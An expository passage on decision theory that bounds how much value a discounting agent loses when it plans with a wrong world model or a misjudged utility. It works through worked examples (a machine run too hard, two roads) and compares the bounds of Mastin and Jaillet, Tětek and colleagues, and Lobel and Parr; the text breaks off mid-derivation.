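# Value loss from imperfect world models in discounted decision-making

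## What does it mean to lose value through a wrong model?

An agent that plans ahead uses a model of its world, which is a set of beliefs about what each action would lead to. Under standard decision theory, it should choose the plan with the highest expected utility according to that model. But the utility it gets depends on the actual world, so it can plan without error and still get less than another plan would have given it. This shortfall is the value lost through the wrong model.

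Mathematicians can put fairly exact limits on this loss when decisions continue forever and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Most of the limits come from the theory of Markov decision processes, which began in operations research in the 1950s, and from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour by trial and error. The theory applies to any agent that has beliefs and a utility function and has to choose, whether it is a person, a firm or a program.

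### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process is a problem in which each action yields a reward and leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A state describes the agent's situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples. The reward is the agent's utility for one step, and by convention it lies between 0 and 1. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to fit this range.

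A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its choices can depend on the whole past or on chance. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in *Reinforcement Learning* that there is a single policy that uses only the present state, never randomises, and does at least as well as any other from every starting point. We can therefore speak of the best policy without specifying where the agent starts.

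The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99 and steps of a day, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.99 of the same reward today, and a reward 69 days off counts for half. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), here 100. This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead matter, although a reward on day 100 still has 37 per cent of its weight. Agarwal and colleagues mention that discounting can also be thought of as a chance of stopping. If the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ and the agent adds up its undiscounted rewards until then, the expected total is the same.

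The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. As no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), a ceiling with the name V_max. To compute a value one does not have to add up an endless series. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation ties the value of each state s to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward for the action that the policy picks in s, P(s′ | s) is the probability that this action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The value of a state is the current reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Each state adds one equation and one unknown, so anyone who has the probabilities and rewards can solve for the values. An agent with a wrong model solves the equations with the wrong probabilities. Each policy therefore has two values, the value computed from the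 agent's model and the value the policy earns in the world.

### A machine run too hard

Suppose the agent owns a machine and decides every morning whether to run it hard or gently. A hard day earns 1, but at the end of the day the machine breaks permanently with probability p. A gentle day earns 0.8 and carries no risk. A broken machine earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99.

Machines like this are common in exercises. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes one that makes $100 in any week it keeps running. Maintenance costs $20 and lowers the chance of a failure from 0.7 to 0.4, and the student has to find the best policy over four weeks. The owner in that exercise can also pay to repair or replace the machine. Nobody can do so in the example here, which makes the arithmetic easier and the mistakes worse.

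There are two states, working and broken, and the broken state has value 0. With hard running, the Bellman equation for the working state is V = 1 + 0.99(1−p)V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1−p)). With gentle running, it is V = 0.8 + 0.99V, so V = 80 for any p.

Suppose the agent believes that p = 0.001 when p is actually 0.01. Under its model, running the machine hard is worth 1/0.01099, or about 91.0. This is more than 80, so the agent runs the machine hard. The true value of running it hard is 1/0.0199, or about 50.3.

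| Policy | Value in the agent's model | Value in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Run hard | 91.0 | 50.3 |
| Run gently | 80 | 80 |

The value error of a policy is the difference between the value the agent's model predicts for the policy and the value the policy earns in the world. Comparing the values across a row gives this error, which is about 40.7 for hard running and zero for gentle running. The value loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows, both measured in the real world with the correct utility. Comparing the values down the right-hand column gives a loss of about 29.7, more than a third of the value the agent could have had.

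The mistake behind this looks small. To measure it one needs a distance between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. After a hard day the event in question is that the machine breaks. The agent gives it 0.001, the true probability is 0.01, and the distance is 0.009. The belief error, k, is the largest such distance over all situations and actions, and since the agent is right about everything else, k = 0.009. (The total variation distance is also half the sum of the absolute differences. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work with the full sum, which would be 0.018 here, so formulas from different papers can differ by a factor of two and still agree.)

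Whether a belief error of 0.009 is small depends on the agent's effective horizon. The scaled belief error, x = γk/(1−γ), takes both into account. For the machine, x is 0.99 × 0.009/0.01, or about 0.89. This is close to 1 because a daily error of just under 0.01 accumulates over a horizon of 100 days. The worst-case loss, as a share of V_max, depends on k and γ only through x.

This is easier to understand if we treat discounting as a chance of stopping. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example, with one rewarding state and one worthless state that the agent can never leave, and observe that a chance of falling into the worthless state acts just like heavier discounting. If hard running breaks the machine with probability 0.01, a working day tomorrow is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of one today, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 days to about 50, whereas the agent has planned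 for 91.

### Value error is not value loss

Value error is the difference in one policy's value between two models, whereas value loss is the difference in value between two policies in the same world. Many texts blur the distinction, partly because the best-known theorem, the simulation lemma, is about value error. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in work on exploration, and it bounds value error in terms of model error. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, correctly describe it as comparing a single policy under two Markov decision processes. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish the accuracy of a value estimate from the performance gap of a learned policy. But Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the lemma for what they call the value evaluation error, then call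 the same quantity "value loss" in their comment on it. The second name can mislead readers, because the lemma does not directly bound the value an agent loses by using a wrong model. The lemma does imply a bound on that loss, but it is twice as large.

The factor of two comes from a short argument that Lobel and Parr set out. Start from the true value of the best policy and go to the true value of the chosen policy by way of the agent's model. There are three differences to add up:

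- the best policy's true value minus its value in the model;
- the best policy's value in the model minus the chosen policy's value in the model;
- the chosen policy's value in the model minus its true value.

The middle difference is never positive, because the agent chose the policy that looks best in its model. The loss is therefore at most the value error of the best policy plus the value error of the chosen one. For the machine, the three differences are 0, −11.0 and 40.7, which add up to the 29.7 in the table. The agent overestimated the value of hard running by 40.7, but 11.0 of that error added nothing to the loss, because it only widened hard running's lead over gentle running in the model.

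An agent with a wrong model can misjudge a policy's value without losing any value, and it can lose value even when it correctly predicts the value of the policy it follows. Hard running is the better policy when p is below about 0.0025 and the worse one above that. If the true p is still 0.01 but the agent believes it is 0.003, the agent values hard running at 77.1, far above the true 50.3. Because 77.1 is still less than the 80 it expects from gentle running, it runs the machine gently and loses nothing. If the original numbers are swapped, so that the true p is 0.001 and the agent believes it is 0.01, the agent again runs the machine gently. It expects 80 and gets 80, but it loses 11.0 because hard running would have brought 91.0.

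### Why a sequence differs from a single choice

The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the multi-armed bandit (a choice among levers with unknown payoffs) as a Markov decision process with a single step. In a bandit, a wrong belief loses the agent the difference between the best lever's payoff and the payoff of the lever it pulls. If the agent pulls again, it faces the same levers. In a longer process, an early error also changes every situation the agent faces later.

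Suppose the machine is run hard for one day and gently ever after, instead of gently throughout. The hard day brings in 0.2 more, but it also carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying a machine that would be worth 80 the next morning, or 79.2 after a day's discount, which is an expected loss of 0.792. The net loss from one mistaken day is only 0.592, but the agent repeats the mistake every morning that it still has a working machine. The expected discounted number of such mornings is about 50.25, and 50.25 × 0.592 gives the same loss of 29.7 as before. Agarwal and colleagues call the general form of this calculation the performance difference lemma: the gap in value between two policies is the sum of the losses from each departure from the first policy, over the situations that the second policy actually reaches.

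The loss falls on the days after the machine breaks down. While the machine works, the agent does better by 0.2 a day than it would by running it gently, which comes to about 10.1 after discounting. After the breakdown, it loses 39.8. By then the agent has no false belief that matters, because it knows what a broken machine earns and has no decisions left to make. The loss comes from a false belief that mattered only before the breakdown.

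The agent's forecast also goes wrong gradually. Its estimate of the probability that the machine will still be working tomorrow is off by 0.009. For the hundredth day, its model puts that probability at about 90 per cent, when the true figure is about 37 per cent. The gap peaks at about 0.70 around day 255, then shrinks because the machine eventually breaks in both the model and reality. The gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, however long the error goes on, which is one reason the loss does not grow in proportion to the error.

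### Four ways to fall short

An owner might ruin a machine for reasons other than a wrong belief. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) sort imperfect agents into four kinds in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They had AI systems in mind, but the definitions fit any agent that maximises discounted utility.

Their ignorant agent, like the machine's owner so far, optimises perfectly for the correct utility but has a belief error. Their "misaligned" agent has true beliefs and optimises perfectly, but for a utility that is somewhat off. The name has associations that the mathematics does not need, and "agent with misjudged utility" describes the same thing. Its utility error, e, is the largest difference in any situation between its per-step utility and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an owner who values a gentle day at less than its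 correct utility of 0.8 could run the machine hard even with true beliefs about breakdowns.

The impatient agent has a discount factor below the correct one. Suppose the owner knows that p = 0.01 but discounts at 0.95. At that discount factor, hard running is worth 16.8 and gentle running 16.0, so the owner runs the machine hard every day and, measured at the correct factor of 0.99, loses the same 29.7 as the ignorant owner. Tětek and colleagues leave out the overly patient agent because, they argue, optimising far ahead is difficult, so an agent is more likely to be too impatient than too patient.

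The remaining source of loss is imperfect choice of action. An ε-optimiser knows everything it should but may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. For example, an owner who out of carelessness runs the machine hard on the first day, then gently from then on, would be an ε-optimiser with ε = 0.592.

Tětek and colleagues also measure the other failings in ε, which gives errors in beliefs and errors in utility a common unit they otherwise lack. They show, by the same argument that produced the factor of two, that if an agent's knowledge leads it to misjudge the value of every policy by at most some amount, the agent is an ε-optimiser when judged by the correct knowledge, with ε at most twice that amount. The ignorant owner of the machine is an ε-optimiser with ε = 29.7 when judged by the true p.

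Two features of the scheme affect how one should read such comparisons. First, each error is an upper bound across all situations, so an agent with k = 0.009 may be wrong by that much everywhere or, like the machine's owner, only in one state and for one action. Tětek and colleagues call this a very simple model of bounded rationality and say that an analysis with random errors could give significantly different results. Second, the scheme assumes there is a correct utility function as well as a correct belief. The correct belief depends on facts such as how often the machine actually breaks, but someone has to choose which utility function counts as correct, and Tětek and colleagues choose the human utility function.

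## How much can a wrong model cost at worst?

The value loss is at most twice the largest value error, so we can bound it by bounding the value error that a belief error of k can produce. The usual way to do this is the simulation lemma. Its proof is short and correct, but for an agent that looks far ahead, the resulting bound on the loss soon exceeds all the value the agent could have obtained. Counting the same errors more carefully gives a smaller bound, which can't be improved because in some worlds an agent loses exactly that much.

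In what follows the agent knows all the rewards and is wrong only about which states come next. (Mistakes about the rewards obey a simpler bound of their own.)

### The simulation lemma, step by step

Fix a policy and a state s. Write P for the true probabilities of the next state under this policy and P̂ for the probabilities in the agent's model. V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model. Both values satisfy the Bellman equation with the same reward r(s), so the reward cancels when one subtracts one equation from the other:

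V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · [Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)]

The two sums in the bracket differ both in their probabilities and in their values. To separate the two differences, add and subtract Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′):

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of using the wrong model for one step and the correct values afterward. Turning P̂ into P requires moving a total probability of at most k between states, which changes the average value by at most k times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the first sum is at most k/(1−γ).

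The second sum is an average of the value errors in the next states. Let Δ be the largest value error in any state. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so the second sum is at most Δ. The same holds with the signs reversed, and s was an arbitrary state, so

Δ ≤ γk/(1−γ) + γΔ

and hence

Δ ≤ γk/(1−γ)²

This is the simulation lemma for an agent that knows the rewards. Lobel and Parr reproduce a proof of this kind from lecture notes by Nan Jiang. They measure the model's error as the sum of absolute differences, which is 2k. Multiplying 2k by the largest possible value would give a bound twice as large as necessary, so they first subtract the midpoint of the range, 1/(2(1−γ)), from every value. This doesn't change the sum of the differences times the values, because the differences P − P̂ add up to zero, but it halves the largest number that the differences multiply.

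The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), enters the bound twice because a single wrong step can lose up to 1/(1−γ) in future value, and the agent can be wrong at each of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. If the effective horizon grows from 10 steps to 100 and k stays the same, the bound becomes about a hundred times as large, while the most the agent could collect becomes only ten times as large. Divided by V_max, the bound is γk/(1−γ), which is the scaled belief error x. For the owner of the machine, x was 0.89, so the bound on the value error was 89.1, while the actual value error for hard running was 40.7.

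### Where the lemma overcounts

Values lie between 0 and V_max, so a value error can never exceed V_max. The lemma's bound can be larger than that. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.02, for example, the bound is 198, even though V_max is only 100.

The excess becomes visible if one writes the bound as a sum over time. Suppose that the agent's forecast of its own whereabouts gets worse by k at every step, so that after t steps it is off by tk. The reward at step t has weight γᵗ, and the total error is

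Σ γᵗ · tk = γk/(1−γ)²

which is the lemma's bound again. Lobel and Parr derive the same steady drift directly from the sum of absolute differences and point out that it grows without limit. After 1/k steps, tk passes 1, so more probability has gone astray than there is. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the lemma's bound is 99, and about 73 of this comes from the hundredth step onwards, when tk is already 1 or more.

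Replacing tk by 1 wherever it is larger than 1 would reduce the 99 to about 63. This is still too high, because the overcounting begins at the second step. With k = 0.01, up to 1 per cent of the probability is in the wrong place after one step. The second step can misdirect 1 per cent of the remaining 99 per cent, for a total of 1.99 per cent. The lemma gives 2 per cent because it also counts 1 per cent of the probability that was already misplaced. The excess from one such step is tiny, but it becomes large over hundreds of steps.

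### Two copies of the agent

We can count correctly by comparing two copies of the agent that start in the same state and follow the same policy. The first copy moves between states according to the true transition probabilities, and the second according to the model's. While they are in the same state, they take the same action and get the same reward.

Two distributions at a distance of at most k have at least 1−k of their probability in common. For instance, after a day of hard running, the true probabilities of a working and a broken machine are 0.99 and 0.01, and the model's are 0.999 and 0.001. The smaller probabilities for each outcome, 0.99 and 0.001, add up to 0.991, which is 1−k for this agent. One can therefore draw the next states of the two copies together. With probability 0.991, both copies go to the same state, drawn from the common part. Otherwise, each copy goes to a state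 drawn from what is left of its own distribution. Each copy, taken alone, still follows its own distribution exactly. Probabilists call such a joint draw a coupling, and Tětek and colleagues build their proof on one. Lobel and Parr reach the same result without the two copies, by following the common part of the two distributions from step to step.

At each step, copies that are still together stay together with probability at least 1−k. After t steps they have never parted with probability at least (1−k)ᵗ. If they have not parted, their rewards are equal, and if they have, the rewards differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−k)ᵗ, and the value error is at most

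Σ γᵗ · [1 − (1−k)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−k)) = γk/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−k)))

The two forecasts of whether the machine still works differed most around day 255, by about 0.70. For that day, 1 − (1−k)ᵗ is 0.90, which is much closer to the actual gap than tk, at 2.3.

The same correction fits into the recursion that proves the simulation lemma. In 2012 Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, took this route for problems with a last stage, working backwards from it. Suppose that the value error in the next states is at most Δ. Mastin and Jaillet imagine an adversary who chooses the true probabilities, the model's probabilities and the values of the next states so as to make the present value error as large as possible. The adversary's best plan needs three next states. The agent's state is really worth nothing, and the adversary wants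 it to look valuable. In the model, the adversary takes probability k away from a worthless state and gives it to a state with the highest possible value. The remaining 1−k stays on a worthless state that the model already overvalues by Δ. With discounting and no last stage, the result is

Δ ≤ γk/(1−γ) + γ(1−k)Δ

This recursion differs from the lemma's only in the factor 1−k in the last term. The misplaced probability k already counts as a complete loss, so it cannot also contribute to the Δ term. Solving for Δ gives the sharper bound again.

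### The belief error as odds

The sharper bound becomes simpler as a share of V_max. The expression 1−γ(1−k) equals 1−γ+γk, which is (1−γ)(1+x). Substituting this gives

value error ≤ V_max · x/(1+x)

Treating discounting as a chance of stopping explains the form of this expression. After each reward, the process stops with probability 1−γ. With probability at most γk, it continues and the two copies separate. Otherwise, it continues with the copies still together, and the same step repeats. The scaled belief error, x = γk/(1−γ), is therefore the worst-case odds that the agent's model and the world diverge before the process stops, and x/(1+x) is the corresponding probability.

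The process stops with a fixed probability at each step, so the expected number of rewards still to come when the copies diverge is 1/(1−γ), no matter how long the process has run. In the worst case, one copy gets all of these rewards and the other gets none, which gives the factor V_max.

This also explains why the error grows more and more slowly as k increases. Doubling a small k nearly doubles the probability that the copies separate in time. When k is already large enough that they probably will, doubling it mainly makes them separate sooner.

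The lemma's bound, x, is 1+x times the new bound, x/(1+x), so it is 10 per cent too high when x = 0.1 and twice what it should be when x = 1. Lobel and Parr note that the lemma's bound is the linear approximation to the new one around zero error, so no bound proportional to the error can be better. The lemma's bound is a good guide for an agent whose mistakes are rare compared with its horizon.

Their two-state example also shows that the value error can reach the sharper bound. The rewarding state actually lasts forever, but in the model it has a probability k of falling into the worthless state at each step. The opposite mistake also reaches the bound. If the machine's owner believes that hard running never breaks it, when the true probability is 0.009, the owner expects 100 and gets 52.9. The difference of 47.1 is exactly V_max · x/(1+x). With the original numbers the value error was a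 little smaller, 40.7, because the machine eventually broke down in the owner's model as well.

### Why the loss can be twice the value error

For the loss to be as large as possible, the model has to be wrong about two policies in opposite directions. It has to undervalue the best policy, so that the agent passes it over, and overvalue a bad one, so that the agent takes it. Each of these errors can be as large as V_max · x/(1+x). The largest loss occurs when the two policies look equally good in the model, since any visible lead of the bad policy would be error that does no further damage. The bound is

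value loss ≤ V_max · 2x/(1+x)

as long as x is at most 1. At x = 1 the right-hand side reaches V_max, and from there on the bound is V_max itself, because nobody can lose more than there was to get.

Mastin and Jaillet derive the factor of two by splitting the loss slightly differently. The first part is the highest value attainable in the world minus the highest value attainable in the model, and the second is the value error of the chosen policy. In the worst case, both parts are positive and equally large.

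An agent can lose value even when the first part is zero, meaning that its model gives the right figure for the best attainable value. Some researchers have judged models by comparing the best attainable value in the model with that in the world. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) gives an example showing that this comparison does not bound the loss. As a separate, simple example, suppose one door leads to reward 1 forever, another leads to reward 0 forever, and the agent's model swaps them. The best attainable value is V_max in both the model and the world, but the agent chooses the door with reward 0 and loses all of V_max.

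If the agent values the best policy correctly, it loses at most its error in valuing the policy it chose, which halves the general bound. The machine's owner valued the best policy, gentle running, correctly because they knew it carried no risk. For this owner's x, the general bound is 94.2 and the halved bound is 47.1, while the actual loss was 29.7. An owner could lose almost 47.1 if a gentle day earned just under 1 and the owner believed that hard running never broke the machine, when it really did so with probability 0.009.

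### Two roads

This bound can be reached because both of its terms can be at their maximum together. Bounds that add two worst cases often can't be reached, since the circumstances that make one term large may keep the other small. The example below adapts one that Mastin and Jaillet constructed for problems with a last stage and no discounting. They remark that similar examples exist with discounting, and the reader can check this version in a few lines.

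A traveller at a fork must choose between road A and road B, each of which ends at one of two places that the traveller can never leave. The rich place gives a reward of 1 at every step, so arriving there is worth V_max, and the poor place gives none. At every step along a road, the road ends with probability k and continues with probability 1−k. The traveller knows these probabilities but is wrong about where each road ends.

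| | Pay per step on the road | Really ends in | Ends in, according to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | x | the rich place | the poor place |
| Road B | 0 | the poor place | the rich place |

On either road, the true and believed distributions agree on 1−k of the probability and disagree on the remaining k, so their total variation distance is k. The traveller's beliefs are true everywhere else, so the belief error is k.

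The chance of being in the rich place at the next step is worth γk · V_max now. By the definition of x, this product is x. On road A the traveller really gets x in pay at every step and, in addition, a prospect worth x. The true value of road A satisfies

V = 2x + γ(1−k)V

In the traveller's model, road A offers the pay without the prospect, and road B offers the prospect without the pay. The believed value of each road satisfies the same equation,

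V = x + γ(1−k)V

so the two roads look equally good. Since 1−γ(1−k) is (1−γ)(1+x), the solutions are as follows.

| | Value in the traveller's model | Value in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Road A | V_max · x/(1+x) | V_max · 2x/(1+x) |
| Road B | V_max · x/(1+x) | 0 |

The two roads tie, so the traveller may take either. If the traveller takes road B, the loss is V_max · 2x/(1+x), which equals the bound. Lowering the reward on road A by a tiny amount breaks the tie. The traveller then strictly prefers road B, and the loss falls short of the bound by an amount that can be made as small as one likes. Mastin and Jaillet instead break the tie by adding a tiny bonus to the bad choice.

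With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.005, x is 0.495, and 99.5 per cent of the traveller's forecast is correct at every step on either road. The traveller expects 33.1 from either road, takes road B and gets nothing. Road A would have given 66.2.

Rewards cannot exceed 1, so the example works as long as x is at most 1. At x = 1, road A gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, both along the road and at its end, yet the traveller turns it down. For γ = 0.99, this happens at k = 1/99. The traveller then values both roads at 50, although road A is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing. For larger k, an agent can still lose all the available value, since it can make the same mistake with the smaller probability of 1/99.

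Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to the bound but does not reach it. Applied to the machine, the example has two ways of running it, both earning 1 a day. Careful running never breaks the machine and careless running breaks it with probability 2k, but the owner believes that each breaks it with probability k and so sees no reason to be careful. If the first reward comes before the first risk, careless running loses V_max · 2x/(1+2x). With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.005, this is 49.7 per cent of V_max, compared with 66.2 per cent in the two-roads example. The owner undervalues careful running by as much as possible. But in the owner's model a carelessly run machine also breaks eventually, so its predicted value is less than that of earning 1 a day forever, and the overvaluation stays below its maximum. Tětek and colleagues therefore claim only that their upper bound is right to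 within a factor of 2, an uncertainty that the two-roads example removes.

### How small an error is dangerous

For a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible losses are as follows.

| Belief error k | Scaled belief error x | Largest loss, share of V_max | Twice the simulation lemma's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 198% |

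In the first row the two bounds nearly agree. In the second, the older bound is almost useless, because the agent cannot lose more than 100 per cent anyway. Generally, the older bound stops being informative at x = 1/2 and the sharper one at x = 1. The sharper bound therefore doubles the range of belief errors for which a guarantee exists, but the guarantee is still weak. An agent that is wrong about one transition in a hundred can lose practically everything if the errors are in the worst possible places.

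An agent can lose everything once γk reaches 1−γ. If 1−γ is read as the chance that the process stops at each step, the process is then as likely to go astray at the next step as to end. This takes a belief error of 11 per cent for γ = 0.9, 1 per cent for γ = 0.99, and 0.1 per cent for γ = 0.999. An agent whose horizon becomes ten times as long therefore needs beliefs about ten times as accurate to keep the same guarantee on the share of value lost. Keeping the same guarantee on the amount lost requires beliefs a hundred times as accurate when errors are small, where this bound agrees with the simulation lemma. The lemma's hundredfold requirement does not hold for large errors, because the loss is by then close to its ceiling.

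An agent with a fixed deadline and no discounting can lose less than these figures suggest. If it collects H rewards and then stops, the sum that gave the value error has H terms without weights, and twice that sum is

2 · [H − (1 − (1−k)ᴴ)/k]

Mastin and Jaillet derive a formula for this case, as do Lobel and Parr. The two formulas agree after adjusting for how they count the horizon, since Mastin and Jaillet count the stages before the last reward and Lobel and Parr count the rewards. With 100 rewards, belief errors of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 can reduce the total reward by 9.6, 42 and 73 per cent. The corresponding figures with γ = 0.99 were 18, 66 and 99.5 per cent, although the effective horizon was also 100 steps.

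Only mistakes made before a reward can put it at risk, so the possible loss depends on how far away the rewards lie. With a deadline of 100 steps, rewards lie 49.5 steps ahead on average. With γ = 0.99, the average distance, weighted by the discount, is 99 steps, because a discounted process has a long tail of distant rewards. Small errors can therefore cause about twice as much loss under discounting as under the deadline.

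Mastin and Jaillet's original example belongs to the deadline case. Their good road also has rewards along the way and a prize at the end, but the rewards shrink from stage to stage, because a prize of 1 per step is worth less when fewer steps remain and the two roads must keep looking equally good. The example reaches the bound as long as the number of stages is at most (1−k)/k, because otherwise the early rewards would have to exceed the maximum reward. The 73 per cent above is just inside this limit.

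### Who found the bound

According to Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, the operations researcher Ward Whitt gave the first bound on what an agent loses by planning in an approximate model in 1978, before the lemma had its name. They add that Whitt's bound required accuracy only in a very localised part of the model. The argument with the two policies suggests why this is possible, since it uses only the value errors of the best policy and the chosen one.

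The simulation lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted algorithms that learn to behave nearly optimally in an unknown Markov decision process after a number of actions that grows no faster than a polynomial in the horizon and the number of states. Such an agent learns the transition probabilities by trying actions. At some point it has to stop experimenting and rely on its model, and the lemma gives how accurate the model must be by then.

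According to Lobel and Parr, Kearns and Singh limited the error in each transition probability, and Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced this in 2003 with a limit on the error in the whole distribution, the kind used here. The difference matters when there are many states. If each of 1,000 probabilities is off by 0.00001, the total variation distance can be as large as 0.005, which at γ = 0.99 is enough to put two thirds of V_max at risk. A limit on individual probabilities therefore leads to a bound that depends on the number of states.

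Such bounds also hold in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses among routines that each last many steps. An earlier bound in that field grew without limit as the number of states increased. Lobel and Parr apply their counting method to it and obtain a bound that still depends on the number of states but never exceeds the highest possible value.

When Mastin and Jaillet took up the problem in 2012, researchers had already designed robust methods for planning against the worst model within some range of uncertainty, and Singh and Yee had bounded the loss from errors in the value function in 1994. Mastin and Jaillet observed that less attention had gone to the simplest case, where someone estimates the probabilities, for example from past demand for a product, and then plans as if the estimates were true. Their paper, which does not cite Whitt, gives the sharp bound, including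 the factor of two.

Tětek and colleagues published the same formula in 2020 as one step in a study of agents that can modify themselves. Their agents respond to whole histories of actions and percepts rather than to states. The proof still works because two copies of an agent that have seen the same history act alike, and it requires only that the error in predicting the next percept is at most k after any history. Mastin and Jaillet also let the probabilities and rewards change from stage to stage. The bound therefore applies well beyond Markov decision processes with fixed probabilities, provided that k is the largest error at any stage.

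In 2024 Lobel and Parr presented the sharp bound on the value error as an improvement on the simulation lemma, citing neither of the two earlier papers. Their paper was the first of the three to prove that the discounted bound on the value error is exact. They mentioned the doubled bound on the loss as a consequence but did not examine whether an agent can lose that much.

The three formulas look different on the page. Here they are for rewards between 0 and 1 and an agent that knows the rewards.

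| | Measure of the belief error | Formula as printed | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastin and Jaillet | k, total variation distance | 2αk/((1−α)(1−α(1−k))) | value loss |
| Tětek and colleagues | ε, total variation distance | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | value loss |
| Lobel and Parr | ε_T, sum of absolute differences | 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)) | value error |

Mastin and Jaillet write α for the discount factor. Lobel and Parr's ε_T equals 2k, so their formula is half of Tětek and colleagues' formula. Putting the two fractions in Tětek and colleagues' formula over a common denominator gives Mastin and Jaillet's formula.

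The remaining discrepancy concerns the factor γ in the numerator. Mastin and Jaillet, like Lobel and Parr, let the agent collect a reward before it moves to the next state, so mistakes about transitions can't affect the first reward, and the earliest reward at risk has weight γ. In Tětek and colleagues' set-up, the utility comes after the percept, so even the first reward depends on a transition. The sum in their proof therefore starts with k instead of γk, and it adds up to k/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−k))), without the γ in the numerator. Their printed formula still includes that γ, which makes it slightly too small for their own convention. The difference is 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and is largest at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward. Such an agent loses nothing from false beliefs about transitions if the reward comes before the transition, but if the reward comes afterwards, the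 agent can misjudge each action by k and lose up to 2k.

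## How much can a misjudged utility cost by comparison?

At a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in an agent's beliefs can make it lose almost all the value it could have had, while an error of 0.01 in its utility reduces that value by at most 2 per cent of V_max, provided its beliefs are true. But the comparison depends on how one measures the two errors, and a utility that is nowhere off by more than 0.01 is hard to obtain.

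### A loss that does not depend on the horizon

The proof by Tětek and colleagues is much shorter than the one for beliefs. Fix a policy. An agent with true beliefs foresees the same situations, with the same probabilities, as the policy will actually bring about. Only the utility it attaches to them is wrong, by at most e at each step. After discounting, these errors add up to at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1−γ)

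so the value error is at most e · V_max. The loss is at most twice the largest value error, which gives

value loss ≤ 2e/(1−γ) = 2e · V_max

As a share of V_max, the largest loss is 2e for any discount factor. It reaches 100 per cent at e = 1/2.

Tětek and colleagues show with a small example that an agent that misjudges utilities by e can lose 2e at every step. The agent has two actions and observes the same thing after either, so it can be wrong only about utility. The correct utilities are 1 and 1−2e, but the agent assigns 1−e to both. Because it sees no difference between the actions, it may always take the worse one. With e = 0.01, the correct utilities are 1 and 0.98, the agent assigns 0.99 to both, and at γ = 0.99 it loses a total of 2 out of a possible 100.

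Less contrived errors can still cause a substantial part of this loss. Suppose the agent is equally likely to estimate each utility e too high or e too low, independently of the others, except that no utility can exceed 1. In the same example, the agent undervalues the better action and overvalues the worse one a quarter of the time. The two then tie, and if the agent breaks ties by choosing the worse action, it loses 2e. Its average loss is therefore e/2 per step, a quarter of the maximum.

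The bound on the average loss per step from a misjudged utility does not depend on the horizon, because the agent still knows how its actions affect its future. An owner who runs the machine hard only because they dislike gentle days still predicts breakdowns correctly. Their utility is off by at most e on any day, so their choices lose at most 2e per step on average. But an owner with a false belief about breakdowns leaves some of the damage out of the calculation, and that damage grows with the horizon.

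The largest losses from an error of 0.01 are therefore as follows.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Error in utility | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2% | 100% |

A misjudged utility and a wrong world model cause about the same loss of value when γ is 1/2. Below that, the misjudged utility becomes the more harmful error, because an agent that gives little weight to future rewards loses little by predicting them wrongly but can still misjudge its immediate reward.

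### Turning a false belief into a misjudged utility

We can explain the gap by rewriting the ignorant agent as one that has true beliefs and the wrong utility.

Write P̂ for the transition probabilities in the agent's model, P for the true ones, and V̂ for the value of each state under the policy that is best in the model. The Bellman equation for this policy has the usual form, except that the agent picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest:

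V̂(s) = max [ r + γ · Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′) ]

Here the reward r and both sets of probabilities depend on the state and the action. Now add and subtract the true average, γ · Σ P(s′) V̂(s′), inside the bracket:

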